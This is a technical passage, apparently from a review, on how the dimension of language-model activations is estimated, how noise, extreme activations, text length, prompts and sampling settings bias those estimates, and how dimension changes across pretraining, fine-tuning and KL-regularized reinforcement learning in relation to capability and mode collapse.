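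Noise also affects estimates of intrinsic dimension, because it scatters neighboring points in every direction. In a test on artificial data with a known local dimension, the TwoNN estimate was far too high. The researchers' corrected participation ratio, computed only from points within a small radius, gave the right value.

### Intrinsic dimension estimates that rise when they can't

Schulte and Rügamer prove that the intrinsic dimension of a network's activations can't increase from one layer to the next, but they also show that the usual estimates do increase, so those increases must be errors in the estimates.

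The proof uses the fact that nearly all network layers are Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit $L$ on how much a layer can stretch the distance between two points. All points within a distance $r$ of an input $x$ must land within $Lr$ of the output $f(x)$. The larger ball around the output therefore contains at least as much probability as the smaller ball around the input:

$$P_{\text{out}}(f(x), Lr) \geq P_{\text{in}}(x, r) .$$

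If the probability within distance $r$ of the input shrinks like $r^D$, the probability within distance $r$ of the output can't shrink any faster, so the output's dimension is at most $D$. A layer can therefore lower the dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a line, but can't raise it.

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and applied Gride to the final token's activations at each layer. The estimates rose in all three models, especially in the early layers. These estimators were already known to underestimate high dimensions, and researchers often use them only for comparisons. Such comparisons would be reasonable if the bias were consistent, but then the estimates should never rise from layer to layer.

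The true intrinsic dimension of text is zero. A vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so the possible texts form a list of separate points, each with its own probability. As a ball of radius $r$ around one of these points shrinks, the probability inside it approaches the point's own probability, while $\ln r$ goes to minus infinity. The pointwise dimension is the limit of the logarithm of the probability inside the ball divided by $\ln r$, so it is zero. This holds for every layer and every checkpoint, so training can't lower the true value.

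Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, accept that their data are separate points and interpret an estimate as the dimension the points would have if they came from a continuous surface. This convention is reasonable, but the estimate then describes the distances between sampled points, which can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

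Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers the distances to near and far neighbors grow by similar amounts. If a point's second-nearest neighbor is typically twice as far away as its nearest, TwoNN gives a dimension of one. Adding 10 to distances of 1 and 2 changes their ratio from 2 to 12/11, which raises the estimate to about eight. The number of axes can't explain the rise in the estimate in the early layers, because it was 4,096 at every layer. The average angle between activations didn't change much either.

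The estimates of intrinsic dimension resembled the entropy of the eigenspectrum, whose exponential is the effective rank. Both rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting published patterns in intrinsic dimension as changes in how variance is spread across linear directions.

The resemblance has limits. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in artificial sentences, the TwoNN estimate fell in every model they tried, but the number of components needed for 99% of the variance rose. Neighbor-based estimates can evidently reflect something that this component count doesn't. A participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension, as it is for the height and arm-span cloud. Lee and colleagues dismissed their participation ratios as "nonsensical" because they were lower than the TwoNN estimates, but the rule they relied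 on is that the intrinsic dimension can't exceed the ordinary rank, which is different from the participation ratio.

Comparisons between checkpoints can still be useful if the texts, layer, sample size and choice of neighbors are the same. A clear change in the estimate then means that the spacing of the activations has changed, though the model may not have lost degrees of freedom. Computing effective rank from the same activations helps show whether the variance has also become concentrated in fewer directions. Schulte and Rügamer propose as a minimum test that a new estimator's values should not rise across layers, though an estimator could pass this test and still give wrong values.

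TwoNN can fail on a simple curve. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix. TwoNN gives an estimate near the correct value of one when the points are placed at random along the helix, but with equal intervals the estimate kept growing as they added points.

Estimating dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbors gives 144 for a line of 200 evenly spaced points. Every point except the two at the ends has a neighbor on either side at exactly the same distance, so its ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is zero. Only the end points, whose ratio is about 2, contribute to the average log ratio, which is about $2 \ln 2 / 200$. The estimate is the reciprocal of this average, so doubling the number of points doubles the estimate.

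Prompts made by filling in a template with every possible combination of words might cause a milder version of this problem, because they aren't a random sample either. Mordacq and colleagues use a different estimator that can serve as a check. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the points, called a minimum spanning tree, and measures how its length grows with the number of points $n$:

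$$\text{length} \propto n^{(d-1)/d} .$$

Adding points to a line hardly changes the total length, while on a surface the length grows like $\sqrt{n}$. This method correctly gave a dimension of one for the helix.

### Extreme activations

A single token can determine the measured dimension of a whole text if its activation is large enough. Many models add a special marker at the start of their input. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that the marker's activation grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers of several models and stays very large through the middle layers.

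Let $M$ be the squared length of the start token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The start token's own direction accounts for at least $M$ of the total, so the largest direction's share is at least

$$p_1 \geq \frac{M}{M + R} .$$

In a text of 1,000 tokens where the start token's activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, $M$ is about 1,000 times $R$. The largest share is therefore at least 99.9%, so the participation ratio is practically 1 however much the other 999 activations vary. Centering the activations changes these values almost not at all.

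To test whether the start token causes the fall, the team removed the first layer's main contribution to that token in Llama 3. The spectral entropy of the middle layers then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. In the Pythia models, the extreme activation first appears around step 1,000 of 143,000 in pretraining. A researcher who included all tokens in the measurement would see the dimension of the middle layers collapse at that point.

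Such a collapse does not necessarily do much harm. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary two-billion-parameter model whose normalized entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers. It averaged 56.1% on eleven tests of ability, compared with 57.2% for a redesigned model that avoided the collapse but also differed in other ways.

Using only the final token of each text avoids the start token, but a few axes with extreme values can still distort the measurement in some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models need hundreds of components to account for as much. In one small Pythia model,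 Lee and colleagues needed fewer than 50 components to reach 99% of the variance on shuffled text, and traced this to a few extreme axes. Raising the threshold to 99.9% reduced the effect.

A researcher can first recompute the dimension without the start token. To check for the effect of extreme axes, they can limit the values on the few axes with the most variance, for example to three standard deviations from the mean, and recompute the dimension. If a drop in dimension disappears after this step, it came from a few extreme values. Those values are a real property of the network, but they are a poor measure of how varied the rest of its activations are.

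### Longer texts

Post-training often changes how long a model's answers are, and some measures depend strongly on length. Yusupov, Antipina and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Metrics and LLMs*, computed eight measures from the activations of several models as they read human and machine-written texts. The human texts averaged 135 tokens, while some models wrote up to 250 when given only a title. On those generated texts, length had correlations above 0.7 with both the method of moments, an estimator of intrinsic dimension, and a norm that mostly reflects the size of the activations. Effective rank was among the measures least affected by length.

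One study controlled for text length by fitting a straight line that predicts each measure from length, subtracting the prediction and analyzing what remained. The identity of the model that wrote a text explained 18% of the variance in effective rank before this correction and 16% after it. For several other measures, the correction removed most of the apparent difference between models.

Text length can affect the measured dimension even when a researcher takes only one activation from each text. Lee and colleagues used artificial sentences of 5 to 17 words and found that the dimension of the final activation rose with sentence length, presumably because longer sentences contain more information. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that participation ratio and effective rank varied with the number of tokens a model had read.

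When two checkpoints generate their own answers, a simple precaution is to cut all answers to the same number of tokens and measure again. If the difference between the checkpoints disappears, length probably caused it, although the later parts of the answers might also have differed in variety. Correcting for length by subtracting a fitted line is riskier, because if the later checkpoint's answers are both longer and less varied, a line fitted to both checkpoints together may remove some of the real change.

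The choice of which model reads the texts matters even more. Yusupov and colleagues found that this choice explained 88% to 97% of the variance in their measures for human-written texts, so a value from one model family can't serve as a baseline for another. When one model reads another's output to measure its behavior, the reading model should stay the same throughout.

### Prompts, templates and sampling settings

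The measured dimension also depends on the prompt. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), a model classified the sentiment of sentences. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the dimension of the activations within each sentiment category, even though the weights stayed the same. If a developer adds examples to a test prompt between two checkpoints, the resulting drop in dimension could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

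Some effects of a prompt do not change the participation ratio. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) compares activations for the same content after two different instructions. Much of the difference was a shift of all the activations together, or a rotation with uniform scaling, and neither changes the ratio. But reproducing the geometry of the second instruction almost completely also required stretching some directions more than others, which does change the ratio.

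Chat templates cause a similar problem. A template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Post-trained models are usually designed to use one, while base models are often run on plain text, so the final token of a prompt may be a template marker for one checkpoint and an ordinary word for the other.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures how much the exact position can matter in GLM, a model whose template ends with a marker that opens its reasoning. It compared the activations just before this marker with those at its end, using 64 mathematics problems in each of eleven languages. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.645, even though both came from the same run on the same problem. It would be unwise to assume that the dimension is the same at both positions, although this result doesn't show that it differs.

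Running both checkpoints in every format is a good check for the effects of prompts and templates. If the later checkpoint has a lower dimension both with plain text and with the template, the format alone can't explain the drop. A claim about the model in general would be premature if the difference appears in only one format.

The sampling temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 0.5 are 0.94 and 0.06, and the effective number of choices, computed from their entropy, falls from 1.65 to 1.25. The answers would be less varied even though the model had not changed. Developers sometimes recommend different settings for different versions of a model, so using each version's defaults can create a difference or hide one. Repeating the comparison at several shared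 temperatures would show whether the defaults had done either.

Some settings that are supposed to increase variety don't. Schaeffer and colleagues examined earlier work that tried min-p sampling, which excludes tokens much less likely than the most likely one. The earlier team saw little improvement and concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p doesn't increase diversity, so its failure isn't evidence about the model.

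They also criticize that work for comparing answers to the same prompt with a baseline of answers to unrelated prompts. Even when two answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded that work's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some unusual similarity remained, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

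Two training runs can also differ by chance. Oskin trained eight copies of a model with the GPT-2 architecture, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026). Five copies trained normally, and the participation ratios of their early layers ranged from 98.4 to 106.7, a spread of about 8%. The other three predicted text noticeably worse and had ratios between 30.3 and 45.7. A 5% difference between separate runs of this model could therefore be chance, while a fall by half would be well outside the normal range. Successive checkpoints of a single run share their starting weights and may vary less, so each run needs its own estimate of normal variation.

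## Activation dimension across training stages and its link to capability

Ordinary training changes the dimension of a model's activations by far more than the 8% that separated Oskin's normal runs. The dimension can double or triple during pretraining and then fall. Some later stages raise it and others lower it, so whether a fall is unusual depends on when it happens.

### Collapse, expansion and compression in pretraining

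Li and colleagues followed two families of open models through pretraining, using the developers' published checkpoints. The Pythia models have between 160 million and 12 billion weights, and the two OLMo-2 models have about one billion and seven billion. At each checkpoint, the team computed the effective rank from 15,000 passages of web text.

In every model, effective rank collapsed at the start of training, while the learning rate was still rising. It then grew two- to threefold before falling again. The larger OLMo-2 model had further rises and falls late in training.

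The models' abilities changed from phase to phase. Early checkpoints from the collapse wrote repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt. During the expansion, the models picked up short phrases from their training data. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions on trivia questions with those of a simple lookup program. The program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data and counts which tokens followed it there. About 89% of these runs were at most five tokens long. Agreement between the models and the program peaked near the end of the expansion, then leveled off or dipped slightly.

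Accuracy on the trivia questions began to rise steeply only around that point, so most of the improvement came during the compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases. A developer who took the falling effective rank as a sign of lost ability would have stopped these runs just as the models were getting good at the trivia questions.

Across the checkpoints of each model, effective rank and SciQ accuracy had correlations between −0.62 and −0.89. This doesn't establish that a lower dimension is better, because anything that falls for most of a training run will correlate negatively with accuracy. During the expansion, accuracy and effective rank rose together, so the negative relationship doesn't hold throughout training. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

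### A small model with the same phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a model simple enough to analyze. Its first matrix turns each input into a short list of features, and its second turns those features into a score for each class, much as the last step of a language model turns an activation into a score for each token. They trained the model with cross-entropy, the usual pretraining loss, which is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability.

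The features have some strength $\sigma_i$ along each direction. If the two matrices start out balanced and the inputs don't interfere with one another, each strength changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta \, g_i \, \sigma_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ depends on how closely the remaining prediction errors line up with direction $i$. A strong direction therefore tends to gain more than a weak one. But if $g_i$ were the same in every direction, all the strengths would grow by the same percentage and effective rank would not change. The phases must come from differences in $g_i$.

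The model first learns to separate the most common classes, which cause most of the errors. As it becomes more confident about those classes, its features spread out and effective rank rises. It learns the rare classes last. Because there are fewer features than classes, the rare classes can't all have their own directions, so the model encodes them along directions it already uses, mainly the largest. That direction then grows faster than the others, and effective rank falls even though the model can now distinguish more classes.

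Real language models meet both conditions in this explanation, because some tokens are far more common than others and a vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries. In the small model, the compression disappeared and effective rank kept rising when all classes were equally common, or when there were nearly as many features as classes. The compression also disappeared when squared error replaced cross-entropy. The small model is linear, unlike a real network, so the experiment shows that these conditions can produce the phases but not that they do so in Pythia or OLMo-2.

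### Opposite changes in post-training

To study post-training, Li and colleagues used Tülu 3.1 8B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained from a Llama 3.1 base model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR.

There is a plausible mathematical reason for the rise under DPO. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more likely the model has become to give the preferred and the rejected answer than it was before DPO. The loss for one pair of answers is

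$$-\ln \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} ,$$

so training lowers the loss by pushing the two scores apart. Some methods for training image networks have a loss of the same form, except that they compare each correct match with many wrong ones. Those methods also raise the dimension, as the network learns more and more features that distinguish the examples.

The explanation for SFT is less certain. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra dimensions store details of the example answers, which would make the model less robust on other kinds of requests. They took checkpoints from different points in OLMo-2 1B's pretraining and fine-tuned each on a collection of dialogues from Anthropic. Later checkpoints had a higher effective rank. After fine-tuning, they predicted unseen dialogues from the same collection better, but did no better or slightly worse on a different collection. This fits their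 explanation, but the experiment varied the length of pretraining, which changes much more than the dimension.

The fall in activation dimension under RLVR came with mixed results on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the final model did better than the DPO version at pass@16, but worse than both the DPO version and an intermediate RLVR checkpoint at pass@256.

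When a model rarely solves a problem, a change in its success rate can be hard to see at small $k$. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, and training lowers this to 0.1%. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts falls from 15% to 2%, and gains on other problems can easily outweigh this small loss. In 256 attempts, the chance falls from 92% to 23%. Researchers dispute whether such results mean a model has lost an ability or only uses it less often. The same fall in effective rank accompanied better results at small $k$ and worse results at large $k$.

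These directions of change come from one model and one training recipe, so they are a provisional baseline. Based on Tülu, we would expect activation dimension to fall during RLVR but not during SFT or DPO.

### Differences between layers

The normal pattern also depends on the layer measured. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer. They looked mainly at the vector added to the activation by each layer's feed-forward component, which processes every token separately. The estimated dimension of these vectors typically rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle of the network and declined toward the output. The estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, although the activations had between 768 and 4,096 entries.

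Joshi and colleagues converted the activation at each layer directly into token scores, as if the network ended there, to find where a model's answer becomes fixed. On science and mathematics exam questions, accuracy rose most steeply just after the peak in dimension. The hump appeared only when a model's accuracy rose well above the baseline. Schulte and Rügamer's proof implies that the rise in measured dimension in the early layers can't be an increase in the true intrinsic dimension, but the hump could still be a useful sign that the spacing of the activations changes shortly before the answer becomes fixed.

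The shape of the profile also depends on the task. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2024) found a clear hump when models sorted news articles by topic, but no consistent hump when they judged whether two questions were duplicates. Fine-tuning changed the later layers more than the early ones, even though every layer had adapters of the same size. A fall in the last layer may therefore be much smaller, or absent, in the middle of the network.

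The last word of each prompt also affects the measured dimension. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that texts ending in nouns had a higher intrinsic dimension than texts ending in prepositions, but the order reversed once both groups had the same number of distinct final words.

### Evidence that a lower dimension is better

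The best evidence for a link between a falling dimension and better performance comes from *Less is More*. It trained tiny two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 197, which means subtracting 197 from any sum that reaches it, so 155 plus 88 gives 46. Each network saw between 10% and 50% of all possible sums, and all of them soon got nearly all of those sums right. The networks that saw 10% or 15% did not learn to add new pairs within 60,000 updates. Those that saw more did learn, but only after a delay. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorization to understanding grokking.

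The average local dimension of the activations distinguished the two groups, although training accuracy could not. The dimension rose in all the networks over the first few thousand updates. It then dropped in the networks that were learning to add, at about the time their accuracy on new sums started to improve, and stayed almost flat in the others. The team computed it from the training sums alone. As in Ratzon and Barak's artificial worlds, the dimension fell when the networks found the rule behind their data.

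The same team also used RoBERTa in a system that tracks what a user wants during a conversation. The system's loss on unseen conversations reached its minimum after 7,500 updates, which would normally be a reason to stop training. But its accuracy kept improving and its local dimension kept falling until both leveled off after about 25,000 updates.

A third experiment trained BERT, a similar model, to recognize emotions in dialogue. Its local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 during the first pass through the data, then rose to about 8 over the later passes. The loss on unseen dialogues also rose after the first pass, a standard sign of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. However, the model's average score across emotions, counting each equally, kept improving until about the third pass, while a score that gives common emotions more weight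 declined after the second. As the dimension rose, the model got better at recognizing rare emotions and worse at recognizing common ones.

These models are much smaller than current language models, and the tasks are narrow. Because the estimates aren't comparable between architectures, *Less is More* recommends comparing a fine-tuning run only with its own starting point.

### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

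Janapati and Ji tested whether the link holds in larger models, with 7 to 13 billion weights. They compared two ways of teaching a model a task: fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples with low-rank adapters, and putting a few worked examples in each prompt without changing the weights. The table gives average accuracy over four models for three of their eight tasks.

| Task | No examples | Ten examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
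|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 68.5% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 37.4% | 43.1% | 67.6% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 44.9% | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| Intrinsic dimension across layers | Baseline | Higher | Close to baseline |

Janapati and Ji found that fine-tuning gave higher accuracy and a lower dimension than putting ten examples in the prompt. But models given no examples had about the same dimension as the fine-tuned ones and much lower accuracy on most tasks. In five of six experiments that varied the number of examples in the prompt, however, the dimension peaked where accuracy was at or near its best. Janapati and Ji conclude that dimension may not be directly related to accuracy. They also report that in an earlier study by Doimo and colleagues, fine-tuned models instead generally had a higher dimension than prompted ones.

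During fine-tuning, the dimension sometimes fell at first but generally rose later. This seems to contradict *Less is More*, which found that fine-tuning lowers the dimension on the data used for it. Overfitting could explain much of the difference. Janapati and Ji trained for fifteen passes through the data to follow these changes, and found that the models tended to overfit after about four. BERT's dimension also fell early and then rose during overfitting.

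Joshi and colleagues found only a weak link between dimension and accuracy. Llama models with a lower dimension in the last layer tended to be more accurate, but the correlation's strength varied greatly between data sets, and the correlation disappeared when they included only models that performed above the baseline. It may therefore have come mostly from the difference between models that could do a task and those that could not. If so, it would be of little use for comparing two competent checkpoints.

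They also found that adding examples to the prompt lowered the dimension of the last layer. Janapati and Ji found that the first few examples usually raised the dimension, but they averaged over all layers, so a rise in the middle layers can outweigh a fall in the last one.

### Small directions that matter

A dimension can change without a matching change in ability, partly because a direction's variance is a poor guide to its usefulness. The deletion experiment by Li and colleagues shows this most clearly in Pythia-1B, which normally answers 83.8% of SciQ questions correctly. With only the ten largest directions of its activations, it answered 22.5% correctly, about chance for four-option questions, and with the fifty largest it answered only 31.8%. With the ten largest directions deleted and the rest kept, it answered 84.9%. In all six models tested, deleting the ten largest directions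 changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

The participation ratio can barely change when an activation loses its small directions. For an activation with 4,096 entries whose eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent of 2, deleting every direction after the fiftieth lowers the participation ratio from 2.50 to 2.44, or about 2%. If a model with such a spectrum depended on its small directions as much as Pythia-1B does, this deletion would remove most of its ability to answer these questions. Effective rank is more sensitive to the small directions, but it doesn't measure how much the model uses them either.

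### Reinforcement learning and internal pathways

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* that reinforcement learning makes a model's internal activity more diverse. Li and colleagues measured something different when they found that effective rank fell during RLVR, so the two results may not conflict.

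Zhang and colleagues treat a model as a graph. Each layer has two main components, and every component's output feeds into all the later ones, so there is a connection between each component and every later one. They estimate a connection's importance by how much the loss would change if they removed it. Removing every connection in turn would take too long, so they use the approximation

$$I = -\nabla_{H} L \cdot O ,$$

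where $O$ is the earlier component's output, $H$ is the later component's input and $\nabla_H L$ is the rate at which the loss $L$ changes with that input. A single run forward and backward through the network gives the estimates for all connections.

They compared four pairs of models with about seven billion weights on mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. In three pairs, the second model had gone through reinforcement learning on answers it generated during training. In these pairs, connections became more important on average, and the entropy of the importance scores generally rose. For DeepSeekMath, for example, this entropy rose from 0.26 to 0.41 on the MATH benchmark, computed over the first part of each solution. The exceptions occurred mostly when the team analyzed only the first few percent of a solution. In the fourth pair, which used DPO, the entropy rose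 on some problem sets and fell on others.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning exposes a model to many different solutions that it generates itself, including unusual ones, which they argue strengthens connections that SFT had left mostly idle. DPO instead uses a largely fixed set of answers.

A model can have more active connections without its activations varying in more directions. For example, if ten components all add to the activation along the same line, they form ten important connections but only one direction. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen many connections while the last layer's activations become concentrated along fewer directions.

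The entropy also differs from the one in effective rank. Zhang and colleagues compute it from a histogram of the importance scores. If every connection were equally important, all the scores would fall in one bin and the entropy would be zero, while the effective-rank formula, applied to each connection's share of the total importance, would give its maximum. Their result therefore shows that the importance scores became more varied, but not whether the activation covariance gained or lost dimensions.

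### Training settings that change the dimension

Routine training choices can make two models differ in dimension. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 models, systematically varying the training settings. The models had 4 million to 75 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The researchers mainly measured the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each token.

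Larger batches, which use more text per update, consistently raised the effective rank. As batch size grew, the loss first fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero during training, also raised the effective rank, but the smallest models predicted text best with weak weight decay. Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both the effective rank and the loss.

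Models that predicted equally well could have very different effective ranks. Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, the effective rank of the matrix ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum.

The team also measured the activations at the final token. Across all 108 models, the effective rank of these activations had a correlation of 0.77 with the loss, so models with higher-rank activations tended to make worse predictions. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix had the opposite relationship with the loss, with a correlation of −0.70. After the team controlled for the training settings, these correlations shrank to −0.12 and −0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Adding either measure to a prediction based on model size, computation and amount of training text raised the explained variance by less than one percentage point.

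Model size probably explains much of the raw correlation for activations. Smaller models make worse predictions, and they may also use a larger fraction of their fewer available directions. Together, these effects would be enough to produce a positive correlation without any direct link between dimension and quality.

Kulkarni and colleagues also examined a case where a fall in effective rank had seemed to cause damage. Pythia-14M gets worse at predicting text near the end of its training, just as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops sharply. Neither problem appeared when the team trained a model of the same size in nearly the same way but with one difference in the design of its layers. Another version, trained with smaller batches and less text, reached a much lower effective rank without an increase in loss. Its effective rank declined gradually, though, so the speed of a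 fall may be more informative than the level reached.

A low effective rank was sometimes harmful. Some of the smallest models with weak weight decay predicted text well despite a very low effective rank, but became much worse after quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. An ordinary test before quantization would have missed this weakness.

These results may not carry over to large models, since the biggest model in the study is about a hundredth the size of Tülu 3.1 8B. They also describe the weights in the unembedding matrix, whose effective rank was a poor guide to that of the activations, which changed much less between training settings. Among the 75-million-weight models, a higher effective rank of the matrix was still associated with lower loss after controls (correlation −0.48). This is weak evidence that the link is stronger in larger models, because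 there were only 18 models of that size. But some of the best models had a relatively low effective rank, and Kulkarni and colleagues advise against stopping a training run just because the effective rank is falling.

### Judging the direction and size of a change

A rise or a fall in dimension can accompany either better or worse performance.

| | Performance improved | Performance got worse |
|---|---|---|
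| Dimension rose | Expansion phase of pretraining | Common emotions during BERT's later training |
| Dimension fell | Compression phase of pretraining; learning to add | Tülu with 256 attempts per problem during RLVR |

The size of the change is also not enough to determine how capability changed. BERT's local dimension fell by 27% as it learned to recognize emotions, and effective rank can more than double in pretraining while a model is mostly learning short phrases. None of these studies shows how to convert a percentage change into an amount of ability gained or lost, and the deletion experiment makes it doubtful that a general conversion exists.

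It is more useful to compare a run with an earlier run of the same recipe at the same stage. If effective rank on general web text rose during SFT in the earlier run but falls in the new one, the first thing to check is whether batch size, weight decay or learning rate differed. A fall that appears only on the fine-tuning data is probably ordinary specialization, like RoBERTa's on dialogues. A sudden drop that no change in settings explains is a reason to test the model's ability directly, including pass@k at both small and large $k$, since Tülu's results at 16 attempts alone would have looked like pure progress.

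## Telling mode collapse from the removal of wrong answers

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes. Suppose that two correct answers to a problem are always 0.1 apart by some measure of meaning, and that a wrong answer is 0.5 away from every other answer. If a share $c$ of the answers is correct, the average distance between two answers is

$$0.1\,c^2 + 0.5\,(1 - c^2) .$$

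Raising accuracy from 50% to 95% lowers this average from 0.40 to 0.14, even though the correct answers are as varied as before. Mode collapse can also lower the average by making the correct answers more alike, so a drop in the average doesn't show which change caused it.

### How rewards concentrate probability

Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the one that training started from:

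$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the new model's probability of giving the answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability, and $R(y)$ is the reward. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities move further apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

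*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) rewrites the objective as a constant minus $\beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$ itself, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. DPO has the same ideal solution, because it targets the same objective.

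For any two answers, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \, e^{(R(a) - R(b))/\beta} .$$

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this ratio to argue that the objective itself leads to a loss of variety, because a small difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability.

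Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A standard reward model would give A a reward about 0.20 higher than B, the natural logarithm of 55/45. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the ideal model's behavior depends on $\beta$ as follows.

| $\beta$ | Share of answer A | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.09 |
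| 0.01 | Over 99.9999% | 1.00 |

The model reproduces the split among the raters when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak, it almost always gives the answer that a slight majority of them prefer. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes this second effect for questions on which people reasonably disagree.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because an exponential is never zero and so every answer keeps some probability. That is true, but the probability can be negligible. With $\beta$ at 0.01, answer B would appear about once in 500 million samples.

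A common explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, in which the new model comes first, puts little penalty on a model that covers only one peak of the target, while forward KL penalizes a model for missing any peak. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard expectation, with reinforcement learning minimizing reverse KL and SFT minimizing forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. If the target has nearly all its probability on one answer, even a model that covers the whole target will give that answer almost every time.

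### When all correct answers earn the same reward

RLVR typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any two correct answers get the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the ideal model as in the reference model. If the reference model uses one correct method 8% of the time, another 2% of the time, and is wrong otherwise, the ideal model with a very weak penalty uses them 80% and 20% of the time.

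In this case, ideal training removes the invalid answers and keeps the relative frequencies of the valid ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the result the filtered model. Rare methods stay rare compared with common ones, which *SAGE* (2026) counts as a fault because the rare methods may be distinct ways of reasoning. If a trained model's correct answers are more alike than the filtered model's, something other than the removal of wrong answers must be responsible.

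One possible cause is that a real network can't represent the filtered model exactly. Suppose a reference model gives ten correct answers 5% of the time each and is wrong in the other half of its attempts. Training might be able to keep all ten at the cost of a 1% error rate, or to settle on a single answer with no errors. The objective gives these two models scores of about

$$0.99 - 0.64\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 3.00\beta .$$

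The single answer wins whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.004. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues in general terms that a weak penalty pushes a limited network toward ever fewer valid answers, and presents this as a qualitative prediction.

The path that training takes can also narrow the correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes training that only maximizes average reward, in a simple model that adjusts a score for each answer. The probabilities of two answers $i$ and $j$ then change according to

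$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j ,$$

where $a$ is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. For two correct answers, $a$ is the same, one minus the model's accuracy. The more common answer gets the larger update because the model gives it more often, so its lead grows.

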